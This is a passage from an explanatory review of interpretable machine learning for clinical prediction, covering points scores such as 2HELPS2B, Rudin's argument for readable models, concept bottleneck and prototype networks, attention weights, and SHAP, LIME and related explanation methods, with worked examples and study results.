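If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is kept only if it corrects the predictions for at least ten patients in every thousand. Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists, but Rudin's group has solved the problem exactly for some datasets.

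Points scores are additive models with few inputs and whole-number weights, so staff can add them up in their heads. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand, but the 2HELPS2B score, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients, came from an algorithm called RiskSLIM. The algorithm searches for the most accurate logistic regression with whole-number weights between −10 and 10 and a limited number of items. Struck, Ustun, Rudin and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, applied RiskSLIM to 5,427 electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

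The score has six items. Brief rhythmic discharges count two points. A previous seizure and four other EEG patterns count one point each. The published risks match log-odds equal to the score minus 3, so a patient with two points has log-odds of −1 and a risk of 27%, like the ward patient.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues then checked the predictions on 2,111 new patients at six centres (*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, 2020).

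| Score | Predicted risk | Seizures in the original data | Seizures in the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set. The area under the curve was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data. The score also performed well when neurologists calculated it from only the first hour of recording. The researchers therefore recommended one hour of monitoring for patients with no points, 12 hours for those with one point and at least 24 hours for the rest.

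Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score at a hospital in Taiwan on the shorter recordings that most hospitals use. The share of patients with a seizure in the next 24 hours rose from 12% at a score of 1 to 100% at scores of 4 or more, although only five recordings scored that high.

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas hospital system that added the score to its EEG reports in January 2025. The aim was to cut monitoring of low-risk patients by 30%, and the paper reports a cut of 22.5%. That figure matches the drop from December, the month with the longer monitoring time of the two before the change, to February, the month with the shortest time after it. Averaged over all the months before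 and after the change, monitoring fell from about 27 hours to 22.6, or by about 16%. Patients with no points were still monitored for 16.4 hours instead of the recommended one hour. The hospitals also counted two points as low risk, whereas the 2020 study had put such patients in its high-risk group. Staff could read the score easily, but this did not ensure that they followed its recommendations or agreed on its cut-offs.

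A readable formula may also have inputs that are not readable. The table of points does not show why a neurologist judged a stretch of EEG to be a brief rhythmic discharge, and that judgement alone can raise a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 27%.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses models like these to argue that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

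One premise is that readable models help staff avoid errors. Staff need to find a model's faults, and they often know facts about a case that are missing from the database. If they can read the model, they can see whether it already takes those facts into account. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. But the risk of typing errors is a reason to use fewer inputs, whether or not the model is readable.

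Rudin also argues that post-model explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If a simple substitute matches the black box for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the black box for the other 10%, and users do not know which patients those are. Even a substitute that always matches may reach its predictions differently. For example, a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal record may be easy to imitate with one that uses race, because race is correlated with both.

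This is a strong objection to substitute models, but not all post-model explanations use them. For example, the statement "with a normal lactate, the model would have given this patient 15%" is incomplete but true, and anyone can check it by running the black box again with the changed value.

A readable model is assumed to be a faithful explanation of its own predictions, and this is true for the ward patient. It matters less in practice as a model grows, because people then read only part of the computation.

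The remaining premise is that readable models lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table. Rudin expects this because, with a limited set of patients, many different models usually fit the data almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a given disease.

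Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin admits that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but considers a flawed model worse. If no readable model is as accurate as the black box for some task, the case for using one no longer follows directly, and somebody has to weigh the benefits of reading the model against the patients it would misjudge.

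### How much accuracy readability costs

Caruana and colleagues compared readable models with two kinds of black box, random forests and boosted trees, on two clinical tasks. A random forest averages the predictions of many large decision trees. Boosted trees add up the predictions of many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The figures are areas under the curve, where higher is better.

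| Model | Readable form? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees on readmission. Logistic regression was behind the best model by 0.014 on pneumonia and 0.031 on readmission. The gap was much wider on another of the pneumonia datasets from the 1990s, where logistic regression reached 0.77 and a neural network 0.86. How much accuracy developers give up for readability therefore depends heavily on which readable model they choose. Part of logistic regression's deficit may come from how developers prepare the inputs. Medical experts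 had divided age and other measurements into bands for it, and the additive model also lost about 0.01 when it used those bands.

A short points score can also be slightly less accurate than a larger model. In the 2017 seizure study, a logistic regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for the six-item score. This means that out of every thousand pairs of recordings, one with a seizure and one without, the short score ranks about 18 fewer correctly. The study did not include a black-box model, which might have done better still. Optimising the points directly did improve calibration. A standard logistic regression method limited to the same size and to whole-number points ranked patients equally well, but its calibration error was 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for the directly optimised score.

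Rudin warns that such comparisons often make complex methods look better than they are, because journals prefer papers that report large gains and researchers tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Researchers who introduce readable methods, including Caruana and colleagues, have the same incentives. All these results date from 2017 or earlier, so they cannot show how additive models compare with the strongest methods of 2026.

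Imrie and colleagues are more cautious than Rudin, noting that black boxes have become standard for images and text and have also been more accurate in some other settings, though far from always. Developers still use both approaches. Of the 98 models reviewed by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, 40 were black boxes with post-model explanations, and half of the readable ones were regression models. Where a study had several models for the same task, the review kept the best performer, so in many studies a readable model either performed best or was the only one. But the review excluded models without an explanation, so it may have missed some accurate black boxes.

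For tables with a few dozen clinical measurements, the evidence supports Rudin's claim better for additive models than for logistic regression. It does not justify assuming that an additive model will be as accurate as a black box on a new task. A hospital can check this by fitting both to its own records and comparing their accuracy. Rudin's weaker proposal would require sellers to do roughly the same.

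### How people can misread a readable model

Inputs that rise and fall together make individual weights unreliable. Urea and creatinine, for example, both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose the two were always equal on a common scale. A model with weights of 0.8 on urea and 0 on creatinine would make the same predictions as one with 0.4 on each, or one with 1.5 and −0.7. In the last version, creatinine appears to protect patients. When real measurements are almost perfectly correlated, a small change in the training data can shift the weights from one version to another.

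Rudin regards this instability as an advantage, because experts can choose the version they find easiest to interpret. However, if doctors choose the version that agrees with what they already believe, the model seems more plausible without any new evidence that it is right.

A model's size can also make it hard to read. The readmission model in Caruana and colleagues' paper has 4,456 terms, so they presented only the six largest for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The top four terms were the patient's hospital stays over a lifetime and over the past twelve, six and three months, which overlap. Each listed number is exact, but the six terms together add only about 1.5 to the log-odds, while this patient's total is about 4.8 above the baseline. More than two thirds of the increase therefore comes from terms that the reader does not see.

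Readers may also mistake contributions for causes. For another patient at high risk of readmission, the largest contribution came from prednisone, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the next largest from drugs used in chemotherapy. The researchers inferred that the patient had a cancer that was responding poorly to aggressive treatment. Stopping the drugs would lower the model's estimate, but it might well harm the patient. A predictor's curve also changes shape if developers add or remove a related predictor and retrain the model.

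Some details of a curve may reflect hospital routines or chance. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second may reflect noise or doctors treating very old patients differently. For heart rate, staff had recorded zero for 91% of patients, meaning that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. The data contain no values between 40 and 120, so the curve across that range, where most healthy people are, is not based on any patient's recorded heart rate. A doctor could see this only if the display also showed the number of patients behind each part of the curve, as the researchers recommend.

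They chose graphs over equations partly because some users are uncomfortable with numbers, but they did not test in their paper whether doctors read the graphs correctly. The interviews about the diabetes dashboard suggest that doctors might misread them. The dashboard's model was also readable, but the healthcare workers explained its prediction using recommended ranges that were not part of the model.

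## Can models for images and signals be built to give their own reasons?

An additive model is readable because each of its inputs, such as age or lactate, means something to a doctor, but a single X-ray pixel or EEG voltage reading means nothing on its own. Models for images and signals are therefore usually neural networks. Developers can still make the last steps of such a network readable by having it score named medical concepts before it gives a diagnosis, compare the case with stored examples, or display the weights it uses to combine parts of the input. A doctor can then follow some of the calculation in those last steps, but the earlier layers remain a black box.

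### From image to concepts to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into two steps. A network g turns the image x into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second model f turns the scores into a prediction:

concept scores = g(x)

prediction = f(concept scores)

The concepts form a bottleneck because the image can affect the prediction only through the concept scores. Experts have to label the training images with the concepts as well as the diagnosis, but new images need no labels.

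Suppose a model scores three concepts in a photograph of a mole, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and f is a logistic regression with invented weights:

log-odds of melanoma = −3 + 1 × asymmetry + 2 × irregular border + 2 × several colours

| Scores used | Asymmetry | Irregular border | Several colours | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 48% |
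| Doctor sets border to 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.7 | 15% |
| Doctor sets colours to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |

If a doctor sees that the border looks irregular only because a hair crosses it, they can set the border score to 0, which lowers the model's risk estimate from 48% to 15%. The drop also shows the doctor that the border score accounted for most of the original estimate.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, predicting the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. One bottleneck model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The ordinary network did better on photographs of birds, misidentifying 17.5% compared with 19.9% to 24.3% for the bottleneck models. The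 knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the severity grade. For a disease with less settled signs, a list of concepts may leave out something important.

Correcting the model's scores for two concepts per X-ray reduced its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections, with no clinician involved, by replacing the scores with values that radiologists had already recorded. The result therefore shows how much accurate corrections help. A doctor in a clinic would first have to notice which scores were wrong, and might introduce new mistakes.

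Corrections also take time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial test datasets for these models, therefore limits how many concepts a person may correct and applies the same rules to every design. The choice of correction matters too. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, which a text classifier then reads. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes with the most errors. But the researchers took each concept from the correct class, which revealed part of the answer, and a doctor who is still looking for the diagnosis cannot choose corrections this way.

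### What a concept score can hide

A concept's name describes what the developers wanted the network to detect. If most moles with irregular borders in the training data had a ruler beside them, the network could learn to score "irregular border" from the ruler. The shortcut would then affect the concept score instead of directly affecting the diagnosis, and the concept's medical name could hide the problem.

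Koh and colleagues tested a related problem by pasting each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffling the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share a concept such as wing colour, so that concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and a bottleneck model is less likely to rely on any one of them.

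A score can also carry information that has nothing to do with its name, which researchers call leakage. If developers train both steps together, training minimises

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

With a small λ, training can produce slightly wrong concept scores if they improve the diagnosis. For example, the network might score the mole's border 0.95 instead of 0.8 whenever it detects a ruler. A doctor would read both scores as "irregular", but the change raises the predicted risk from 48% to 55%. One of Koh and colleagues' knee models, trained with a λ of 0.01, fits this account. Replacing its concept scores with the correct values made its predictions slightly worse, so its second step was evidently using the scores as something other than measurements of the concepts.

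One remedy is to train the second step separately, on the experts' concept labels instead of the network's scores, so it cannot learn a hidden code. On the knee X-rays, this version was the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected, but its error without corrections was 0.435, compared with 0.418 for the other two versions. Developers therefore have to decide whether they expect doctors to make corrections.

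The second step may be unreadable too. In the knee models it was a small neural network, so a doctor could change a concept and see the result but could not read the rule. Replacing the network with a linear formula made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained a set of small decision trees to imitate the second step. The trees show which combinations of concepts matter and suggest which concepts a person should check first. On four datasets, checking those concepts improved accuracy significantly even when only a few corrections were allowed. The trees are an exact account of the second step if developers use them in its place, but Rudin's objection to substitute models applies if developers keep the original and use the trees only to explain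 it.

### A concept model for fetal scans

Late in pregnancy, staff estimate a fetus's growth by measuring its head, abdomen and thigh bone on ultrasound. The measurements are reliable only if the image shows the right cross-section, called a standard plane. *I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) presents a concept model that checks whether an image shows a standard plane. Simple yes-or-no concepts were unreliable because image quality varied widely, so the model has two layers of concepts. The first outlines the anatomical structures. The second scores properties such as symmetry and how clearly each structure is visible, and the model bases its assessment on these scores.

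Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, developed a modified version with 9,352 images and reported that it classified 96.3% of test images correctly. That figure is inflated because nearly two thirds of the dataset's images showed other views, such as the spine or placenta, which the model recognised perfectly. When it labelled a head image as a standard plane, it was right only 57% of the time.

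Two experts then checked the model's output on 120 images. They agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the property scores in 74.2%. After that, 46 clinicians from six hospitals each looked at 12 images with the model's explanations. They rated the outlines useful 72.4% of the time and the property scores 75.0%. Trainees rated the property scores useful less often than experts did (66.7% compared with 80.1%), although trainees presumably have the most to learn from such feedback.

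Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and rated Bashir and colleagues' study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias. However, the study measured clinicians' opinions and did not test whether the feedback led to better scans. The clinicians had no version without explanations for comparison. They also could not change a concept and see how the output responded, which is the main practical advantage of a concept bottleneck.

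### Comparing a case with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*. The network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. It needs no concept labels, which is useful when features are easier to point to than to name.

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to mammograms. The model classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with radiating spikes, a typical sign of cancer).

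The network's first layers divide the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describe each patch with 512 numbers. The model computes the squared distance d between these numbers and those of each prototype, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities in the image. It then takes a weighted sum of these averages for each type of margin.

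The final model has 11 prototypes, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The distances below are invented. Each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own type and −1 for the others, as at the start of training.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Contribution to "spiculated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 0.1 | 2.4 | +2.4 |
| Indistinct | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Circumscribed | 9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
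| Total | | | 1.6 |

The same calculation gives −1.8 for "indistinct" and −3.0 for "circumscribed". Converting the three totals into probabilities gives "spiculated" about 96%.

A prototype starts as a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any image. At intervals during training, the algorithm replaces those numbers with the ones for the closest patch from a training image. The patch a radiologist sees is therefore the one the model uses in its calculation.

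Comparing images with prototypes did not stop the model from using shortcuts. When Barnett and colleagues first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms, it was accurate, but only 51% of the area that best matched its prototypes lay within the lesion. They then had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and changed the training to penalise matches outside the marked areas. The share within the lesion rose to 94%, although only 41% lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked.

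On 78 test images, the model's area under the curve for the type of margin was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for a black box. But the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,136 images they collected, mostly because the margin was obscured, so the result does not cover such cases. For malignancy, the figures were 0.84 for the prototype model, 0.87 for the black box and 0.91 for the radiologists' own estimates. With only 75 images, these differences could be due to chance.

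The model calculates a malignancy score as −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated, then converts it into a probability. Radiologists generally regard indistinct margins as suspicious, so a doctor might well question the −10. But the three margin scores depend on one another, so a single weight may mean little on its own, as with urea and creatinine.

Barnett and colleagues argue that radiologists need reasons from a model more than another probability. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any mass with a risk of cancer above 2%, so an estimate of 5% leads to the same recommendation as one of 95%. Barnett and colleagues did not test whether the model's reasons help radiologists, and they leave that to later work.

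### Similar to the network but not to a person

The final sum in a prototype network shows exactly how much each prototype contributes to the prediction, but the distances behind it are computed from learned features with no stated meaning. Two patches may be close because both show spikes, or because they have the same brightness or grain. A radiologist who sees the patches side by side has to guess which similarity the network used.

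According to *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), a follow-up to the mammography model, the original prototypes often marked more than the lesion's margin, and sometimes the entire lesion, so users had to analyse the margin themselves. The new version compares images at several scales so that a prototype can pick out finer details.

Other repairs help people interpret the match. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what the patches have in common, such as a shade of blue. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) alters properties such as colour, shape or texture and measures how much the similarity changes, which is in effect a post-model experiment on a network designed to explain itself.

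### The EEG reading study

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a prototype network that sorts EEG recordings from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". It compares a whole 50-second recording with 45 stored ones. Thirty of these represent a single category. The other 15 lie between two, because the patterns blend into one another.

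The average area under the curve was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for an existing black box. The gain may not come from the prototypes, because the new network started from the black box's trained weights and used 50 seconds of recording, while the black box used 10. On recordings from another hospital, the figure was 0.85.

The researchers invited 13 people to test the system, and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, but no EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and everyone did better with help. Decisions took an average of 25 seconds without help and 32 with it. Five people worked without help first, so practice could have inflated their results. But the three who had help first also scored an average of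 20 percentage points higher with it, so practice cannot explain the whole gain.

The study does not show that the prototypes caused the improvement. The screen displayed a similar stored recording next to a bar chart of the model's probabilities, and participants could simply have chosen the highest bar. One participant praised the probabilities, and another said the system "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". A third group that saw only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. Experts also largely agreed on the recordings used, so these were probably easier than usual. Better accuracy with a prototype model does not guarantee caution. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which such explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

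Barnett and colleagues claim "perfect fidelity" for their explanations, but add that only the final steps are interpretable. A clinician still has to infer how the height or spacing of the waves affects how similar the network rates two recordings. The network's measure of similarity also differs from the experts' categories. On average, 71% of a recording's ten nearest neighbours had the same label as the recording, but for seizures, which are rare in the data, the figure was 31%.

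Researchers can test directly whether the examples a network treats as similar also look similar to doctors. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) presents a model that detects epileptic discharges by comparing each recording with several others. For the study, five physicians ranked candidate recordings by their similarity to each of 100 inputs, providing a human standard for judging the model's choices.

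### How attention weights work

An attention layer combines parts of the input according to weights that the network computes afresh for each patient. Suppose a network processes three hospital visits. It gives each visit i a relevance score eᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

It also computes a value for each visit, multiplies that value by the visit's weight and adds up the results. Real networks use long lists of numbers as values, but here each value is a single invented number and the total is the log-odds of readmission.

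| Visit | Relevance score | Weight | Value | Contribution | Contribution with first two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0.67 | +1 | +0.67 | +0.24 |
| March | 1 | 0.24 | +1 | +0.24 | +0.67 |
| June | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The estimated risk is 69%. For images, the network weights patches of the image instead of visits. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models and many image models, each patch has two lists of m numbers, a query q and a key k. The relevance of patch j to patch i is qᵢ · kⱼ / √m. Every layer repeats this calculation with several sets of weights in parallel, so producing a single heat map means selecting from them or averaging them.

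The network did use the displayed weights, but they do not show the values, so the weight on the June visit doesn't reveal that this visit lowered the estimate. Earlier layers may also have mixed the visits together, so a large weight on June may reflect information carried forward from January.

### Can the weights change without changing the output?

In the table, swapping the weights for January and March leaves the risk at 69%, but a heat map would now point the doctor to March. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such changes in trained text models. They shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same. Very different weights often gave equivalent predictions. The original weights also often did not correlate with gradients, which measure how strongly the output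 responds to small changes in each input. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model. A trained network computes its weights from the input, so it might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. The paper proposed four tests. The first replaces attention with equal weights. If accuracy stays the same, the task did not need attention. The second retrains the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The third gives the finished weights to a simpler model to see whether they help it. The fourth trains a complete rival model to make similar predictions with different weights. When this produced rival weights, they did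 poorly in the simpler model, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about the task.

The reply weakens Jain and Wallace's general conclusion but does not show that a particular heat map is faithful. If January and March contain the same information, a map that highlights either one may be a reasonable partial account, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from a map that highlights only January that March did not matter.

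In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured the effect on the output. Larger weights tended to have more effect, but with many exceptions, and rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. They called attention a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

Attention can still help developers find faults. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the weights can reveal a problem when people know which parts of the input should matter, though this depends on the network's design. For example, a large weight on the metal marker in a chest X-ray is a good reason to cover the marker and run the model again, but a small weight doesn't make that test unnecessary.

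## How are risk scores from patient records explained after training?

Attention weights exist only in some neural networks. For any other finished model, developers can change a patient's inputs and record how the predicted risk changes. LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors work this way, and integrated gradients does something similar using the slopes inside a neural network. Post-model methods are the most common in clinical research on explanations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found them in over 80% of 31 studies that tested explanations with people. Sun and colleagues reviewed 40 black-box models for surgical infections, 18 of which combined SHAP with an ensemble of models such as a random forest.

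The methods can be compared using an invented example. A black-box model gives a ward patient with fast breathing and high lactate a 40% risk of needing intensive care. The developers then run the model on three altered copies of the patient's record.

| Breathing | Lactate | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10% |
| Fast | Normal | 20% |
| Normal | High | 15% |
| Fast | High | 40% |

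Separately, the two findings add 10 and 5 percentage points to the predicted risk, but together they add 30. The extra 15 points appear only when the patient has both findings, so a method that gives each input a single number has to divide those points between the two.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's risk when the inputs in the set S have the patient's values and all others have reference values. With n inputs, the share of input i is:

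φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. In effect, the formula switches the inputs from reference values to the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order (only two orders for two inputs), and averages what each input adds.

| Order | Fast breathing adds | High lactate adds |
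|---|---|---|
| Breathing first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Lactate first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The shares sum to the 30-point rise. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies this idea to prediction models. They proved that only one way of dividing a prediction into shares has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up exactly.

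An input's Shapley value can differ from the amount by which the risk would fall if that input became normal. A doctor who subtracts lactate's 12.5 points from 40% would expect a risk of 27.5% with normal lactate, but the model gives 20%. The Shapley values of the two findings also don't show that the findings reinforce each other. Imrie and colleagues point out that feature attributions generally do not show such joint effects.

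Calculating the shares exactly requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, and 55 inputs have about 36 quadrillion combinations. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the shares exactly for models such as random forests.

### The choice of reference patient

The shares depend on the patient whom the developers use for comparison.

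| Reference patient | Reference risk | Breathing's share | Lactate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 10% | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Normal breathing, high lactate | 15% | 25 | 0 |
| Fast breathing, normal lactate | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Average of the first two rows | 12.5% | 21.25 | 6.25 |

The model, the patient and the 40% risk are the same in every row. If the reference patient also has high lactate, lactate cannot explain why this patient's risk is higher. SHAP usually averages over a background group of patients, as in the last row, so a hospital that uses a sicker background group will get different explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, warns that some versions are sensitive to arbitrary baselines. A display of SHAP values is therefore incomplete unless it names the background group.

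### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a simple model g to the black box f in the neighbourhood of one patient. LIME generates artificial records by randomly altering the patient's values and runs the black box on each. It gives each record a weight w, which is larger for records closer to the patient, and chooses the g that minimises:

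Σ w(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + a penalty for complexity

Here x′ is an artificial record and g is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A simplified version can use just the four records in the example. Suppose the patient's own record has a weight of 1, the records with one normal value ½ each, and the record with two normal values ¼. Without the penalty, the best fit is:

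estimated risk = 3.3 + 20 × fast breathing + 15 × high lactate

For the patient, this gives 38.3% instead of 40%. The coefficients sum to 35 points, although the actual rise is 30. If all four records had equal weights, the coefficients would be 17.5 and 12.5. The explanation therefore depends on what the developers count as "near". Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of fit give the Shapley values for any number of inputs, and Kernel SHAP uses them.

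### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference record x⁰ to the patient's record x, averages each input's gradient, or slope, along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

Suppose that b and l measure how far breathing and lactate have moved from normal (0) to the patient's values (1), and that a network computes:

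risk in % = 10 + 10b + 5l + 15b²l

This formula gives the same four risks as before. On the line, b and l both equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for breathing is 10 + 30α², which averages 20, and the gradient for lactate is 5 + 15α², which averages 10. The shares are therefore 20 and 10 points.

The integrated gradients attributions sum to 30, as the Shapley values do, but divide the total differently. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because Shapley values use only the four risks in the table, whereas integrated gradients also depends on the network's predictions for values in between. Integrated gradients needs a smooth model, so it does not work on decision trees.

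### Counterfactuals and anchors

Attributions divide up a patient's risk, but a nurse may want to know why that risk was high enough to trigger an alarm. A counterfactual addresses this question by showing a changed record whose risk falls below the alarm threshold, and most algorithms search for the smallest such change. In the example, if the threshold is 25%, either normal breathing or normal lactate would cancel the alarm, lowering the risk to 15% or 20% respectively. Imrie and colleagues warn that showing only one counterfactual can mislead, because a prediction usually has several. Here, a display that shows only the breathing counterfactual might suggest that lactate is irrelevant.

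An anchor is a rule whose conditions are enough to keep the prediction the same, with high probability, whatever the other inputs are. For an alarm that goes off at a predicted risk of 25%, the rule is "if breathing is fast and lactate is high, then alarm", since neither finding is enough alone. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 18%, "if breathing is fast, then alarm" would be enough. The rule's precision is the share of matching records that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all records that match. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, describe anchors as a development of LIME. An advantage of anchors is that their conditions define which other patients they apply to.

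### Permutation importance

To measure permutation importance, developers shuffle the values of one input, such as lactate, among all the patients and see how much less accurate the model becomes. This gives a global measure of how much the model's accuracy depends on that input. Averaging the size of SHAP values over many patients also ranks inputs globally, but by how far each one moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. If a model has learned a chance pattern from its training data, the input involved can have large SHAP values but no permutation importance in new patients. A developer deciding which tests to drop from a model needs permutation importance, but it does not explain why the model flagged a particular patient.

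### Three explanations of a ward model

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) applied three of these methods to a neural network that reads 55 inputs over time and estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or go to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained the network on 284,302 hospital admissions. In the study, 39 nurses and physicians rated attributions highest.

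| | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual (CoMTE) | Rule (Anchors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Median of 100 training records | Values borrowed from 100 training records | Altered versions of the patient's record |
| Threshold | None | 95th percentile of risk | 95th percentile of risk |
| Example | The oxygen concentration delivered at 25.8 hours scores 4.5 standard deviations above the average input | Lower heart rate, breathing rate and delivered oxygen, with higher blood pressure, would bring the risk below the threshold | Lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours, and at 25.8 hours oxygen above 21%, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92 |
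| Usual length | 5 to 7 inputs | 3 to 5 inputs | 2 to 6 conditions |

The rule mentions lactate and the counterfactual does not, but the two are consistent because the counterfactual lists changes that are enough to lower the risk, while the rule lists conditions that are enough to keep it high. The cut-offs in the rule are the model's, not medical limits. Room air is 21% oxygen, so "above 21%" means any extra oxygen, and many laboratories would report a lactate of 1.5 as normal.

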